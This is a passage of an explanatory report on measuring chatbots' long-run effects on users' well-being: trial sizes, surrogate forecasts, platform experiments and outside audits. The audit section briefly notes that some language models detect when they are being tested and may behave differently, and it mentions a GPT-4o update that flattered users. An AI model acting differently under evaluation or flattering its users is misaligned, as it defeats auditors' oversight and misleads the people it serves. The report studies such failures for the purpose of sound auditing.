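Zhang and colleagues also found that people who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and that people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. They interpret this as evidence that chatbots displace human company. The estimated link is small. Someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and a full standard deviation less time with others went with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Together, these imply a difference in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations.

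The researchers measured later chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same survey, so they can't establish which changed first. A woman who moved to a new city between the first survey and this one might have lost touch with her friends, become unhappy and started talking to chatbots more. Her answers would fit the displacement theory even if the chatbot had done her no harm. The researchers accounted for well-being a year earlier, but that wouldn't solve the problem, because she hadn't moved yet.

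Drop-out also makes the survey's results less certain, because the 743 people who didn't return may include some who had made friends and lost interest in chatbots, and others who were too unhappy to answer. Among those who returned, heavy use was associated with low well-being. Trials can show whether one causes the other, but so far they have lasted only a few weeks and have mostly studied use that researchers requested.

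### How many people a trial needs

Researchers can also study people who already use a product by paying some of them to stop. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow (2020) recruited Facebook users willing to deactivate their accounts for four weeks for about $100, and randomly chose some of them to do it. Those who deactivated their accounts spent more time with friends and family and scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being.

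In 2025, Allcott and a larger team that included researchers at Meta published a much bigger trial, with about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users, run before the 2020 American election. People who deactivated their accounts for six weeks reported a better emotional state than people who deactivated for only one, by about 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

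If chatbots have effects of this size, most of the trials described above were far too small to detect them. By the usual standard, a trial should have 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For two equal groups and a 5% significance threshold:

People needed per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect size)² ≈ 15.7 ÷ (effect size)²

Detecting an effect half as large therefore requires four times as many people. The last column of the table shows how many people each group would need at the start if only 37% stayed, as in the Character.AI survey.

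| Effect (standard deviations) | Similar in size to | Per group at the end | Per group at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Breakup chatbot after a week | 32 | 87 |
| 0.33 | Flourish, positive feelings | 144 | 390 |
| 0.09 | Leaving Facebook for four weeks | 1,940 | 5,200 |
| 0.05 | Leaving Facebook or Instagram for six weeks | 6,300 | 17,000 |

Detecting an effect of 0.05 would therefore take about 12,600 people at the end of the trial, which means recruiting about 34,000 at the start. Recruiting more people would make up for the lost answers, but it wouldn't correct the bias if the people who left differed from those who stayed.

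Trials need fewer people if researchers measure everyone's well-being beforehand. If the starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the starting score roughly halves the number needed, to about 3,200 per group at the end. The UK trial produced a fairly precise estimate with only about 250 people in its hobby group, partly because it compared each person with their own starting score. This adjustment helps less in longer trials, because a person's score today predicts their score in five years less well than their score in three weeks.

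A small average effect can include large harm to a few users. On a ten-point scale of life satisfaction with a standard deviation of 2, an average drop of 0.05 standard deviations is a tenth of a point. That average could mean that one user in forty is worse off by two standard deviations and the other 39 are unaffected. Luettgau and colleagues looked for harm of this kind by counting people who moved above the threshold for likely depression or anxiety. Around 6% to 8% did so in every condition. A trial would need about 10,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 7% to 8% caused by a product.

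A deactivation trial with regular Character.AI users could test whether chatbots displace human company. Researchers would pay half of the users to stop for six weeks and ask everyone how much time they spent with other people. The result would apply only to people willing to stop for the money, and those most attached to their chatbots might refuse.

### What questionnaires can miss

Most of these trials measured well-being by asking people about it. The PHQ-2, a common questionnaire, has two questions about how often someone has felt depressed or lost interest in things, normally over the past two weeks. The UK trial gave a version of it before and immediately after the conversation. A 20-minute chat can't change the previous two weeks, so different answers afterward would show how people's current mood affected their memory.

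Asking people whether a product helped them is even less reliable. In the Replika trial, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were more likely to say it had improved their relationships, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last day. But their scores on a separate questionnaire measuring social health were no different from anyone else's. In the UK trial, people who followed hobby advice were as likely to say it had made them feel better as people who followed advice about a personal problem.

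Longer trials face the problem of adaptation, people's tendency to get used to changes in their lives. The customer with $30,600 in the bank's own fund may feel just as satisfied two years into retirement as she would have with $40,800, because she has got used to a smaller flat. Whether she has lost anything depends on which account of welfare is used. A tester who asks only about satisfaction will find no loss, so a trial should also record her income.

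People can also change what they mean by an answer. Suppose a man rates his friendships at 7 out of 10, then spends a year with a chatbot that always replies within seconds. His friends treat him as they always did, but he now notices that they take a day to answer, and he rates the friendships at 5. A researcher can't tell from the two ratings whether his social life has become worse or only his opinion of it. Medical researchers call such a change in standards "response shift". For example, seriously ill patients sometimes rate their quality of life surprisingly highly after revising their idea of a good day.

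Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, since the chatbot may change standards only in the group that uses it. Researchers can partly correct for this by asking people at the end to rate their earlier life again by their present standards. If the man now gives last year's friendships a 5 as well, his standards have probably changed rather than his friendships. This relies on his memory, which may also have changed. Researchers can also have people rate the same short description of an invented person's friendships at the start and the end. If the man's rating of the invented friendships also drops by two points, his standards have risen.

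Researchers can also ask about things that depend less on standards, such as how many hours someone spent with friends last week. The nutrition trial compared food diaries with each person's dietary targets, although people can forget to record a snack or choose not to. None of these measures fully describes how someone's life is going, but a chatbot can't improve someone's bank balance just by changing how they feel about it.

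### Models replaced before a trial ends

The UK trial tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o in July 2025. By then, OpenAI had released and withdrawn an update that made the model flatter its users, so people who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT that spring used a different version from the trial's participants. The tested version was 18 months old when the researchers published their results in November 2025.

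A researcher can keep one version of the algorithm running for the whole trial. The result then clearly applies to that version, but nobody may still be using it when the trial ends. Alternatively, she can assign people to a commercial service that the company updates as usual. If the company replaces the model every four months, a year-long trial measures the combined effect of three models. The average effect might be good even though one of the models was harmful, or bad because of a problem that the company has already fixed.

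The second kind of trial is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a company's chatbot for years, because she too will receive the updates. It tests how well the company looks after its users over time, which could change with new managers or a new source of revenue. The first kind is more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether a particular feature, such as memory of past conversations, does people good. She would have to assume the feature will affect users of the next model in the same way, and the UK and DeepMind trials give her reason to be careful about that assumption. In the UK trial, personal information made people slightly more likely to report following GPT-4o's advice, but in the DeepMind trial, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice after the first session. In one of the two personalised groups, the chatbot had no earlier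 conversations to draw on at that point, so the instruction to personalise may have put people off before any personal information could help.

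## Predicting long-run effects from short experiments

Companies that run websites and apps usually test changes for a few weeks at most, but want to know how each change will affect users months later. They rely on surrogates, which are short-run measurements used to predict an effect on a long-run outcome. Anyone who claims that a new chatbot will benefit its users for years has to make a similar prediction, because nobody has used it for that long.

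### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out a forecasting method that many technology companies now use, which combines two sets of records. The new experiment records who received a change and what happened soon afterwards, but not the long-run outcome. Long-run outcomes come from older records, which also contain people's short-run measurements but no information about the change.

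Suppose the bank has tested a new version of its savings assistant for six months and wants to know how it will affect customers' savings after ten years.

1. The bank studies earlier customers to learn how their first six months predicted their savings ten years later. Each extra dollar of monthly deposits went with $90 more in savings, and switching on automatic payments went with $2,000 more.
2. It compares the new customers who received the new version with those who, by chance, received the old one. The first group deposits $10 a month more on average, and the share using automatic payments is 5 percentage points higher.
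3. It multiplies each difference by what the old records say it is worth and adds the results: 10 × $90 + 0.05 × $2,000 = $1,000. This is the forecast effect on the average customer's savings.

The surrogate index is a customer's long-run outcome as predicted from the old records. Let Y be the long-run outcome, S the surrogates and X what the bank knew about the customer beforehand, such as her age. The index is E[Y | S, X], the average outcome among earlier customers with the same S and X. The forecast effect is the difference between the two groups' average indexes.

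Random assignment makes the comparison in the experiment fair. The forecast also depends on two further assumptions, in which "⊥" means "is independent of" and "|" means "given":

- **Surrogacy**, or W ⊥ Y | S, X, where W is the version a customer received. The change affects the outcome only through the surrogates. Once the bank knows a customer's deposits, payments and age, knowing which version she used tells it nothing more about her later savings.
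- **Comparability**, or P ⊥ Y | S, X, where P is whether a person comes from the old records or the new experiment. The past relation still holds, so a new customer has the same prospects as an earlier one with the same deposits, payments and age.

Surrogacy also requires that no hidden cause affects both the surrogates and the outcome. People with secure jobs may deposit more in their first six months and also keep saving for ten years. Persuading someone with an insecure job to deposit more for six months doesn't make her job secure, so the assistant's $90 figure is too high for her. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the same problem on online platforms, where it can lead a company to overestimate long-run effects.

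### When the forecast has the wrong sign

Suppose a chatbot company counts the conversations a user rates as helpful each week and uses that number as a surrogate for her welfare a year later. Each extra helpful conversation per week adds 0.5 points to that welfare. A new version flatters users and raises the number by 2, so the company forecasts a gain of 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 points. But the flattery also makes users more stubborn in quarrels with their friends, which directly lowers their welfare by 1.5 points. The true effect is 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 points.

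A change can improve a surrogate that is good for people and still harm them. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

The company couldn't discover the mistake from its two datasets, because a version that raised the surrogate by 2 and did no harm would have produced exactly the same data. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) explains that nobody can estimate a direct effect of this kind when no dataset contains both the change and the long-run outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that no pattern in the two datasets could contradict their assumptions taken together.

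A tester can still calculate how large a direct effect would have to be to change the conclusion. If the other assumptions hold and the direct effect is at most c in size, the true effect is within c of the forecast. If she had good reason to think that flattery's direct harm to users is at most 0.6 points, she could conclude that the new version adds at least 0.4. She would need separate evidence for the 0.6, such as a trial on how flattery affects friendships.

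Adding surrogates can also help. Athey and colleagues give the example of a shop that judges its advertisements by clicks. If its past advertisements were informative, people who clicked often went on to buy. A clickbait advertisement gets more clicks without making anyone want the product, so a sales forecast based on clicks will be far too high. Also measuring how long people stay on the shop's site after clicking would partly distinguish clickbait from informative advertisements.

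Using several measurements also reduces the effect of noise. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, consider a hidden state, such as satisfaction, that carries the whole effect of a change but that a company can measure only roughly. If the noise in each measurement varies as much as the state itself and is independent of the noise in the others, a forecast captures half of the true effect with one measurement, 80% with four and 90% with nine. Such noise makes effects look too small, whereas the surrogate paradox can make a harmful change look good. More measurements will correct the paradox only if they pick up the harm.

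### A test with nine years of records

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme that California ran for welfare recipients in the 1980s. Officials had assigned people to the programme at random, and researchers had nine years of employment records. In Riverside, the programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later results and tried to predict them, using the relation between early and later outcomes among 13,725 people in three other places.

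| Quarters of Riverside data used | Average effect on employment so far (points) | Surrogate index forecast for nine years (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the forecast was close to the actual nine-year average. Assuming that the early effect would last would have given nearly twice the true figure, because the programme's advantage faded over time. But a forecast after one quarter would have missed most of the benefit, and the researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had data for all nine years. The nine-year average also includes the first six quarters, so the method had less than nine years to predict.

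The full records also let the researchers test the assumptions. With six quarters of data, they found no sign that the programme affected employment except through the surrogates. The comparability assumption failed a statistical test, but the discrepancy was only about one percentage point. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters of data would have shown only that the effect was between −18.6 and +12.4 percentage points.

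Athey and colleagues propose building a public library of surrogates that have predicted long-run results in several studies. This seems feasible for job training, where programmes resemble each other and governments already record who is employed. A library for chatbots would be harder to build, because few researchers have recorded how users' lives went over several years.

### What technology companies have found

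*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) describes what companies had learned about predicting long-run effects from short experiments. The paper came out of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, and its authors include employees of Netflix, Meta, Google and Pinterest. The standard problem is to predict, from a week of clicks, comments and return visits, how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users six months later. The paper notes that developers who adjust a chatbot's model or instructions may face a similar problem.

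The participants thought a change was rarely good in the short run and bad in the long run, or the reverse. Microsoft had reported that it could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant effect changed direction.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 14 days of data to predict average results over 63 days for 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. The forecasts and the 63-day measurements led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. No forecast would have led Netflix to launch a version that the 63-day data showed to be significantly worse.

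The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds. The 63-day average includes the first 14 days, so the two results partly share the same data. Most versions also had no clear effect on either measure, which makes agreement easy. The forecasts identified 65% of the versions Netflix would have launched after two months, and 79% of their picks were correct. Suppose Netflix would launch 100 out of 1,000 versions after two months. A forecast with those rates would approve about 82 versions, 65 of them correctly, and miss 35. With about 52 mistakes, it would be right about 95% of the time, but a rule that rejected every version would be right 90% of the time.

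Zhang and colleagues argue that the shorter tests are still worthwhile for Netflix because it could run up to four times as many, and running about 53% more would make up for the good changes it missed. This is a sensible approach for a company that makes hundreds of small changes and cares about their total effect, but it is less useful to an auditor who has to judge one particular change.

### Changes whose effects reversed

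Sigerson and colleagues also list cases in which the early result pointed the wrong way:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals from the ranking for a random group of users | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
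| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| Bing made its search results less relevant | More effort refining searches | Fewer return visits |

The Facebook users in the first row were a holdout, a group that a company keeps on a different version for a long time to measure lasting effects. The signals that mattered most were those against clickbait and pages that exist mainly to carry ads. After a month without them, users saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. From that month alone, Facebook might have concluded that its protections against clickbait were bad for business.

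The workshop participants suspected that reversals get too much attention because they make good stories. They may be right, but they also agreed that reversals are more common when a company changes the quality of content, tries to get more money from a game's players, or changes prices. The first two changes are the most likely to matter for a user's long-run interest. The reversal rate among thousands of routine tests is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a developer makes a feed more sensational or a chatbot more flattering.

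Even when an effect keeps its direction, its size can change a lot. On social media, an effect on the number of daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If it grows along a simple curve, a one-week test will detect only about 15% of it. At the online radio service Pandora, the effects of playing more ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. At Pinterest, the boost from adding notification badges shrank from 7% to 2.5%.

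The Pandora experiment also shows the risk of learning from past behaviour without an experiment. It ran for 21 months, so researchers could compare its results with estimates from ordinary user records. Those estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even when researchers adjusted for many differences between users. Most companies at the workshop therefore preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments if they had run enough.

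### Learning from past experiments

An index learned from ordinary records treats a difference that an algorithm causes as if it were a natural difference between people. Suppose food-delivery customers who order one meal more than average this month typically order 0.6 more than average two months later, because busy periods pass. If a new ranking raises orders by one a month, the index predicts that the effect will fall to 0.6 in two months. But the ranking will still be in use then and may still be adding one order a month.

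Hartog, Lei and colleagues (*Many Hands Make Light Work*, 2026) found a mismatch of this kind in 196 long experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. The effects of changes on a measurement followed a different path over time from the measurement's ordinary levels. If the assumptions behind the surrogate index had held and the relations had been linear, a difference that large would have occurred by chance about once in 43,000 times. Their alternative method forecasts a new experiment's later effects from those of past experiments with similar early effects.

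This method doesn't assume that the whole effect passes through what was measured early, which is rarely true of a permanent change. A chatbot that someone uses every day will still be influencing her in the second year, and that later influence can't pass through anything measured in her first two weeks. But the method works only if the new experiment resembles the old ones, and it needs many long experiments, which few platforms have, according to Sigerson and colleagues.

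The experiments that companies let run for a long time are also unrepresentative. Teams usually stop a test early if its effect is very large in either direction, and they are especially quick to stop one that is obviously going badly. As a result, companies have less evidence about how the effects of harmful changes develop over time than about how the effects of good ones do.

Using a surrogate as a target can also destroy the relation that made it useful. One workshop participant described a company where people who are active seven days after joining are usually still active after 60. A team could raise seven-day activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days. But if people opened the app on day seven because of the notification, the company would have no reason to expect them to be active on day 60.

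Keeping a holdout for a year or more avoids most of these inferences, because the company observes the later outcome directly. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. But companies often use one holdout to test a series of updates, so the result may not show which update caused a harm. A holdout of individual users also can't fully measure effects that spread between people. If an algorithm encourages people to post angrier messages, people in the holdout will still see some of those messages from their friends.

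### Accurate forecasts of the wrong outcome

Nearly all of these studies predict outcomes that matter to the company, mostly retention, activity and revenue. An accurate forecast of those outcomes doesn't show that users are better off.

In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), for example, a surrogate index predicted how a company's decisions would affect its revenue over 18 months. From the second month on, researchers could not distinguish its estimates from the effect on actual revenue. If the savings bank used the same method to predict its own income, it might correctly forecast that an assistant recommending its 1.2% fund would earn it more for decades, but the average customer would still retire with a quarter less than she could have had.

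Retention is usually a better sign of welfare than clicks, because people eventually abandon products that waste their time. Bing's users did, and the drop in activity in Facebook's holdout is at least consistent with people growing tired of clickbait. But a company's retention figures would look just as good if customers stayed because they hadn't noticed a charge or couldn't stop.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a different target for recommender systems in its 2025 report *Better Feeds*. It wants platforms to design for "long-term user value", meaning outcomes that fit what people want when they think ahead and reflect. It also wants them to run long-term holdouts continuously and disclose how they measure this value. The definition is close to the informed-desire account of welfare and has the same difficulty when a system changes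 what people want. Still, disclosure would let outsiders check whether a platform that claims to serve its users' long-term value measures anything beyond return visits.

### What a surrogate for welfare would need

Medicine tests surrogates more strictly than most technology companies do. In *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, Stijven and Gilbert (2026) describe the standard approach, which compares results across many randomised trials. Each trial measures the treatment's effect on both the surrogate and the outcome patients care about. A surrogate is useful if treatments that improve it more also improve the outcome more. They apply this approach to COVID-19 vaccines, with antibody levels as the surrogate and symptomatic infection as the outcome.

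A correlation between individuals is much weaker evidence. A company might find that people who feel understood by its chatbot in the first week are happier a year later, but cheerful people could be more likely to report both. The company would need to compare several versions of the chatbot and see whether those that made people feel more understood also left them happier after a year.

The result would apply only to similar trials. Stijven and Gilbert point out that evidence from the vaccine trials of 2020 and 2021 may not carry over to vaccines that work differently or to new variants of the virus. A chatbot that remembers years of conversations, or that calls its user unprompted, might differ from today's chatbots as much as a new type of vaccine differs from an old one. Researchers would have to keep checking the surrogate as the products changed.

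This would be expensive if the effects were small. Ten trials might need more than 120,000 people to detect effects as small as those of leaving Facebook for six weeks.

Small effects can also make a useless surrogate look good. Suppose researchers run ten trials of changes that do nothing. In some, chance will put slightly more cheerful people in the group with the new version, and that group will look better both in the first week and after a year. In others, the opposite will happen. The measured short-run and long-run effects will then rise and fall together across the ten trials, although none of them is real. Sigerson and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to split each trial's participants at random and measure the short-run effect in one half and the long-run effect in the other, so that the same chance imbalance doesn't influence both.

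Companies could collect some of this evidence with the holdouts they already run. Facebook could have regularly asked the people in its two-year holdout, and a random sample of other users, about their sleep, friendships and satisfaction with life. It could then have compared the effect on activity with the effect on well-being. One holdout would give only one pair of numbers, but a large platform could run several.

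### Grading chatbots from what they write

Chatbot developers have begun to use a quicker measure, grading replies on how well they support the user. HumaneBench, which the group Building Humane Technology released in 2025, gives chatbots 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. Other language models grade the answers. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, published the same year by the technology company Gloo, grades answers on seven aspects of a good life, including relationships, finances and faith.

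No published study appears to have checked whether people who use chatbots that score higher on either benchmark are doing better months later. The scores are therefore untested as surrogates for long-run welfare, and so are the outcomes that developers generate with simulated hindsight.

The missing evidence doesn't matter for some purposes. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to skip meals, the developer should fix it without waiting for a follow-up survey. The missing evidence matters more when a company uses a small difference in scores to claim its chatbot is better for people than a rival's.

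Such a score satisfies the surrogacy assumption only if the graded replies capture everything about the chatbot that affects the user's life. A grader who reads only one reply, however kind and sensible, can't see that the user has been talking to the chatbot since midnight, or that she used to take the same problem to her sister. A developer may also train a model to write phrases that graders reward, such as a suggestion to talk to a friend. If users ignore the suggestion, the score will rise even though their lives haven't changed.

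Researchers could start by randomly assigning people to chatbots with very different scores. Six months later, they would record how participants sleep, how much time they spend with others and how satisfied they are. Some of the chatbots would need to score well but keep people talking for hours. Otherwise, researchers could not tell whether the score or the amount of use better predicted how people fared.

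## What an outside auditor can and cannot certify

A company that tests its own chatbot can choose which scores to publish, so regulators and customers often want somebody else to check. An outside auditor usually can't read the system's code or its training data. She sends the system test cases, records the answers and decides how far they support a claim about its other users. Chance limits what she can conclude even when the company is honest, and a dishonest company can pass her audit by giving her a different system from the one its customers use.

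### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose the auditor is checking the bank's claim that its assistant recommends the index fund to women and men at rates within two points of each other. With n people in each group and a recommendation rate of p in both, the auditor's 95% confidence interval extends this far on either side of the gap she measures:

Margin = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If the assistant recommends the fund to half of each group, a margin of 2 points takes about 4,800 women and 4,800 men.

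| What the auditor wants to know | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| The gap to within 5 points, half selected | 770 per group |
| The gap to within 2 points, half selected | 4,800 per group |
| The gap to within 2 points, one in ten selected | 1,730 per group |
| The gap to within 1 point, half selected | 19,200 per group |
| That a harm is no more frequent than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 without a harm |
| That a harm is no more frequent than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 without a harm |

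Certifying that a gap is below 2 points takes more people than measuring it to within 2 points. With 4,800 people per group, the confidence interval stays within the 2-point limit only if the measured gap is exactly zero. To have an 80% chance of certifying an assistant that has no gap, the auditor needs about 13,100 people per group. If a group makes up only 2% of the bank's customers, she has to go through the records of 240,000 customers to find even 4,800 of its members.

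Paired tests need far fewer cases, because most pairs get the same answer. If 5.8% of pairs get different answers, as Gao and colleagues found for GPT-3.5-turbo, about 550 pairs would measure the gap to within 2 percentage points. But the result would describe invented applicants.

Auditors need the largest samples to check for rare harms. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations, an auditor who reads 30,000 has about a 5% chance of seeing none. So if she reads 30,000 and finds no dangerous advice, she can rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If she finds one case, she needs about 47,000 conversations to support the same claim. A chatbot that holds a million conversations a day could meet this standard and still give dangerous advice in 100 of them. The conversations she reads also have to resemble real ones, including long ones.

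### Why clever questions don't help

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if a company's models are flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, an auditor cannot beat random sampling by choosing which cases to test, for example by concentrating on applicants near the cutoff.

Their theorem is about a company that answers the auditor's questions and then deploys something else. The new model must give the same answers to the cases she checked, since she could catch the company by asking again. On every other case it can do anything. The question is how wide a range of gaps remains possible, and the answer, on a scale where 2 means anything from −100 to +100 points, is:

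Range = 2 − (share of group A checked + share of group B checked)

Suppose a lender has 500 male and 500 female applicants and approves half of each. The auditor checks a random 100 men and 100 women and finds that half of each sample was approved. The lender could now approve every unchecked man and reject every unchecked woman, which would give approval rates of 90% and 10%, or it could do the reverse. The gap between men's and women's approval rates can therefore vary over a range of 2 − (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.6, or 160 percentage points.

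The formula depends only on the number of checks. A model that can fit any pattern can treat two nearly identical applicants differently, so an auditor who checks its output for one learns nothing about its output for the other.

The sample sizes in the table are still correct. If each group has 500,000 members, checking a random 4,800 from each will measure the audited model's gap to within about 2 points. But a replacement model could match it on every checked case and have almost any gap, so the audit gives almost no evidence about a replacement, however cleverly the auditor chooses the questions.

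Real models have limited flexibility, so Godinot and colleagues also measured how far four common types could shift after an audit of 10% of the data. On the two larger of their three datasets, simple linear models could hardly shift. Models built from decision trees are more flexible and could cover almost the whole range on one of those datasets, but much less of it on the COMPAS records. The study didn't include language models. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than the right to ask questions.

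### When the company deploys a different model

Under the theorem, a shift in either direction is equally bad. An auditor who worries about discrimination against women in particular can do somewhat better, and Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculated how much in *Fairness Auditing*.

To widen the gap in favour of men, the lender has to approve men it had rejected or reject women it had approved. If there are N such men and women in total, the auditor makes B checks, and the larger group has s members, then an unrestricted lender can widen the gap by at least (N − B) ÷ s, whichever people the auditor checks.

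In the example, N is 250 + 250 = 500, so 200 perfectly aimed checks leave room for a shift of (500 − 200) ÷ 500, or 60 points, compared with 80 for a random sample. But if the auditor checks only rejected men and approved women, the lender can shift the gap by 100 points in women's favour, so the total range is still 160 points.

Verma and colleagues then require, reasonably, that the checked cases also reflect the model's actual gap. If the auditor has to check equal numbers of men and women and find the true gap of zero among them, the minimum shift in the example rises back to 80 points. An auditor with a limited budget can't choose a sample that is fully representative and also fully guards the vulnerable cases.

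These are worst cases, because they assume that the company wants the largest possible gap and can deploy any model. A real company would more likely switch to a more profitable model and tolerate the gap. When Verma and colleagues restricted the company to ordinary linear models and neural networks, the shifts were smaller than the theory allows for an unrestricted company, and they shrank as the number of checks grew. Still, if the concern is that a company will swap models, it would take less effort to make it deposit a sealed copy of the audited model, or to keep sampling the answers that customers actually receive, than to ask more questions.

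### When the company recognises the questions

A company that can tell which questions come from the auditor can correct just those answers instead of replacing its model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. This would have made the library look cleaner to the regulators without Meta filtering out scams in general. Some language models can also detect when they are being tested, and may then behave differently than they do with ordinary users.

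A company whose gap is just over the limit can pass an audit by altering very few answers. In an audit of 200 men and 200 women, each altered answer moves one group's rate by half a percentage point, so a company one point over the limit can pass by altering two of the 400 answers.

The auditor can plant cases for which she already knows the system's answer, perhaps because she asked earlier through an ordinary customer account. If the company alters m of n answers and can't recognise the k cases she planted, her chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − m/n)^k. With two altered answers out of 400, five planted cases give her a 2.5% chance and fifty give her 22%.

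The 2026 paper proposes hiding the audited cases in a larger set. The company first answers every case in the set, say 2,000, and locks in its answers. The auditor then retrieves the 400 she wants by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that lets someone look up entries in a database without the owner learning which ones. Because the company doesn't know which answers she will check, it would have to alter answers throughout the larger set to mislead her.

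The researchers simulated companies that tried to hide half of their gap. In each case, the auditor had fifty planted cases and drew half of the larger set:

| Data and groups | Answers altered, ordinary audit | Answers altered, hidden audit | Chance of detection, ordinary | Chance of detection, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
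| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The last row shows how little protection a small group gets. The smaller language group made up about 8% of the cases, so altering a few answers was enough.

The improvement also depends on how much risk of failing the audit the company will accept. In these simulations, the company removed its entire gap from the larger set to make failing as unlikely as possible. A company that accepted roughly an even chance of passing could alter half as many answers, and the auditor would then be no more likely to catch it than in an ordinary audit. The method also doesn't hide that an audit is going on, so the company could answer the whole set with a fairer model than the one its customers use, and only the planted cases might reveal it.

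Even honest companies object to audits that work by questioning the model, because someone who asks enough questions can build a copy of it. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, propose asking only how differently the system treats members of different groups. In their experiments, the answers gave accurate estimates of that difference but were still consistent with several different models. A version of their method still works if a company falsifies some of its replies, as long as each reply is more likely to be true than false.

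### When the company updates the model

Companies usually have legitimate reasons to change a model after an audit. A lender may retrain its model when interest rates rise, or replace a simple formula with a neural network once it has more data. Repeating the audit after every change would be slow, so Ajarra and Basu (2026) asked in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* when one audit can also cover future versions.

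In this scheme, the company tells the auditor which kinds of model it might switch to. She uses the current system's answers to estimate its gap, then looks for models of those kinds with nearly the same gap. She has to find one such model in the weaker form of the audit and all of them in the stronger form, which gives the company a list of approved updates.

Whether the weaker form is possible depends on how many patterns of decisions the permitted models can produce. Suppose there are three applicants, two women and one man, and the permitted models separate approvals from rejections with a straight line. These models can produce all eight patterns of approval and rejection. But the auditor only needs to distinguish patterns that produce different gaps between the approval rates of women and men. Approving only the first woman, for example, produces the same gap as approving only the second.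 Grouping patterns with the same gap leaves five. Ajarra and Basu use this kind of count to define the "SP dimension" (SP stands for statistical parity, which means equal selection rates), and show that a class of models is auditable in the weaker sense exactly when its SP dimension is finite. The number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to the SP dimension.

If the company reserves the right to move to models of unlimited flexibility, no number of cases is enough. Every real model has a limited size, so this impossibility never strictly applies, but a large neural network could require a sample far beyond any auditor's budget. A company that wants its certificate to remain valid after updates therefore has to narrow its options in advance, for example by committing to scoring formulas that use a specified set of 15 characteristics, rather than leaving its engineers free to release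 any model next year.

Ajarra and Basu tried their method on two small datasets, with 1,000 cases and a simple model that the owner might replace with a neural network or a set of decision trees. The estimated gap was off by 2.3 points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 on students' exam results. An error of 2.3 points would be too large to check the bank's two-point claim. The method also preserves the gap only for people like those in the sample. When Amsterdam moved Smart Check from test data to new applications, the bias reversed even though the model had not changed.

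### A short test of an agent's values

An auditor could certify more, with fewer questions, if she could ask a system what it is trying to achieve and rely on the answers. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) worked out how short such an examination could be, comparing it to a driving test. They call a reward-maximising robot aligned with a person if every course of action that is best by the robot's reward is also best by the person's.

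One of their examples is a robot crossing a small island made of squares. The person values reaching the green square at 50, each white square at −1 and each square of water at −50. Two questions are enough to certify any robot on this island. The first is whether it would rather go to the green square than wander over more white ones, and the second is whether it would rather cross white squares than water.

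The test can be this short because the robot's reward is a weighted sum of features that the tester knows, here the colours. Let w be the robot's list of weights and d the features of a better route minus those of a worse one. If the robot prefers the better route, then w · d > 0, which rules out every set of weights that would have favoured the worse one. The tester chooses questions so that any weights that pass all of them lead to the person's best actions everywhere on the island.

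Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester would need only two environments to verify approximate alignment across infinitely many others with the same states and human reward, if she could build any environment and read the robot's complete plan in each.

The proofs depend on strong assumptions:

- The robot is rational, in the sense that it always takes an action that is best by its own reward.
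- In the short test, its reward depends only on features that the tester also has on her list.
- It answers questions about its preferences truthfully.

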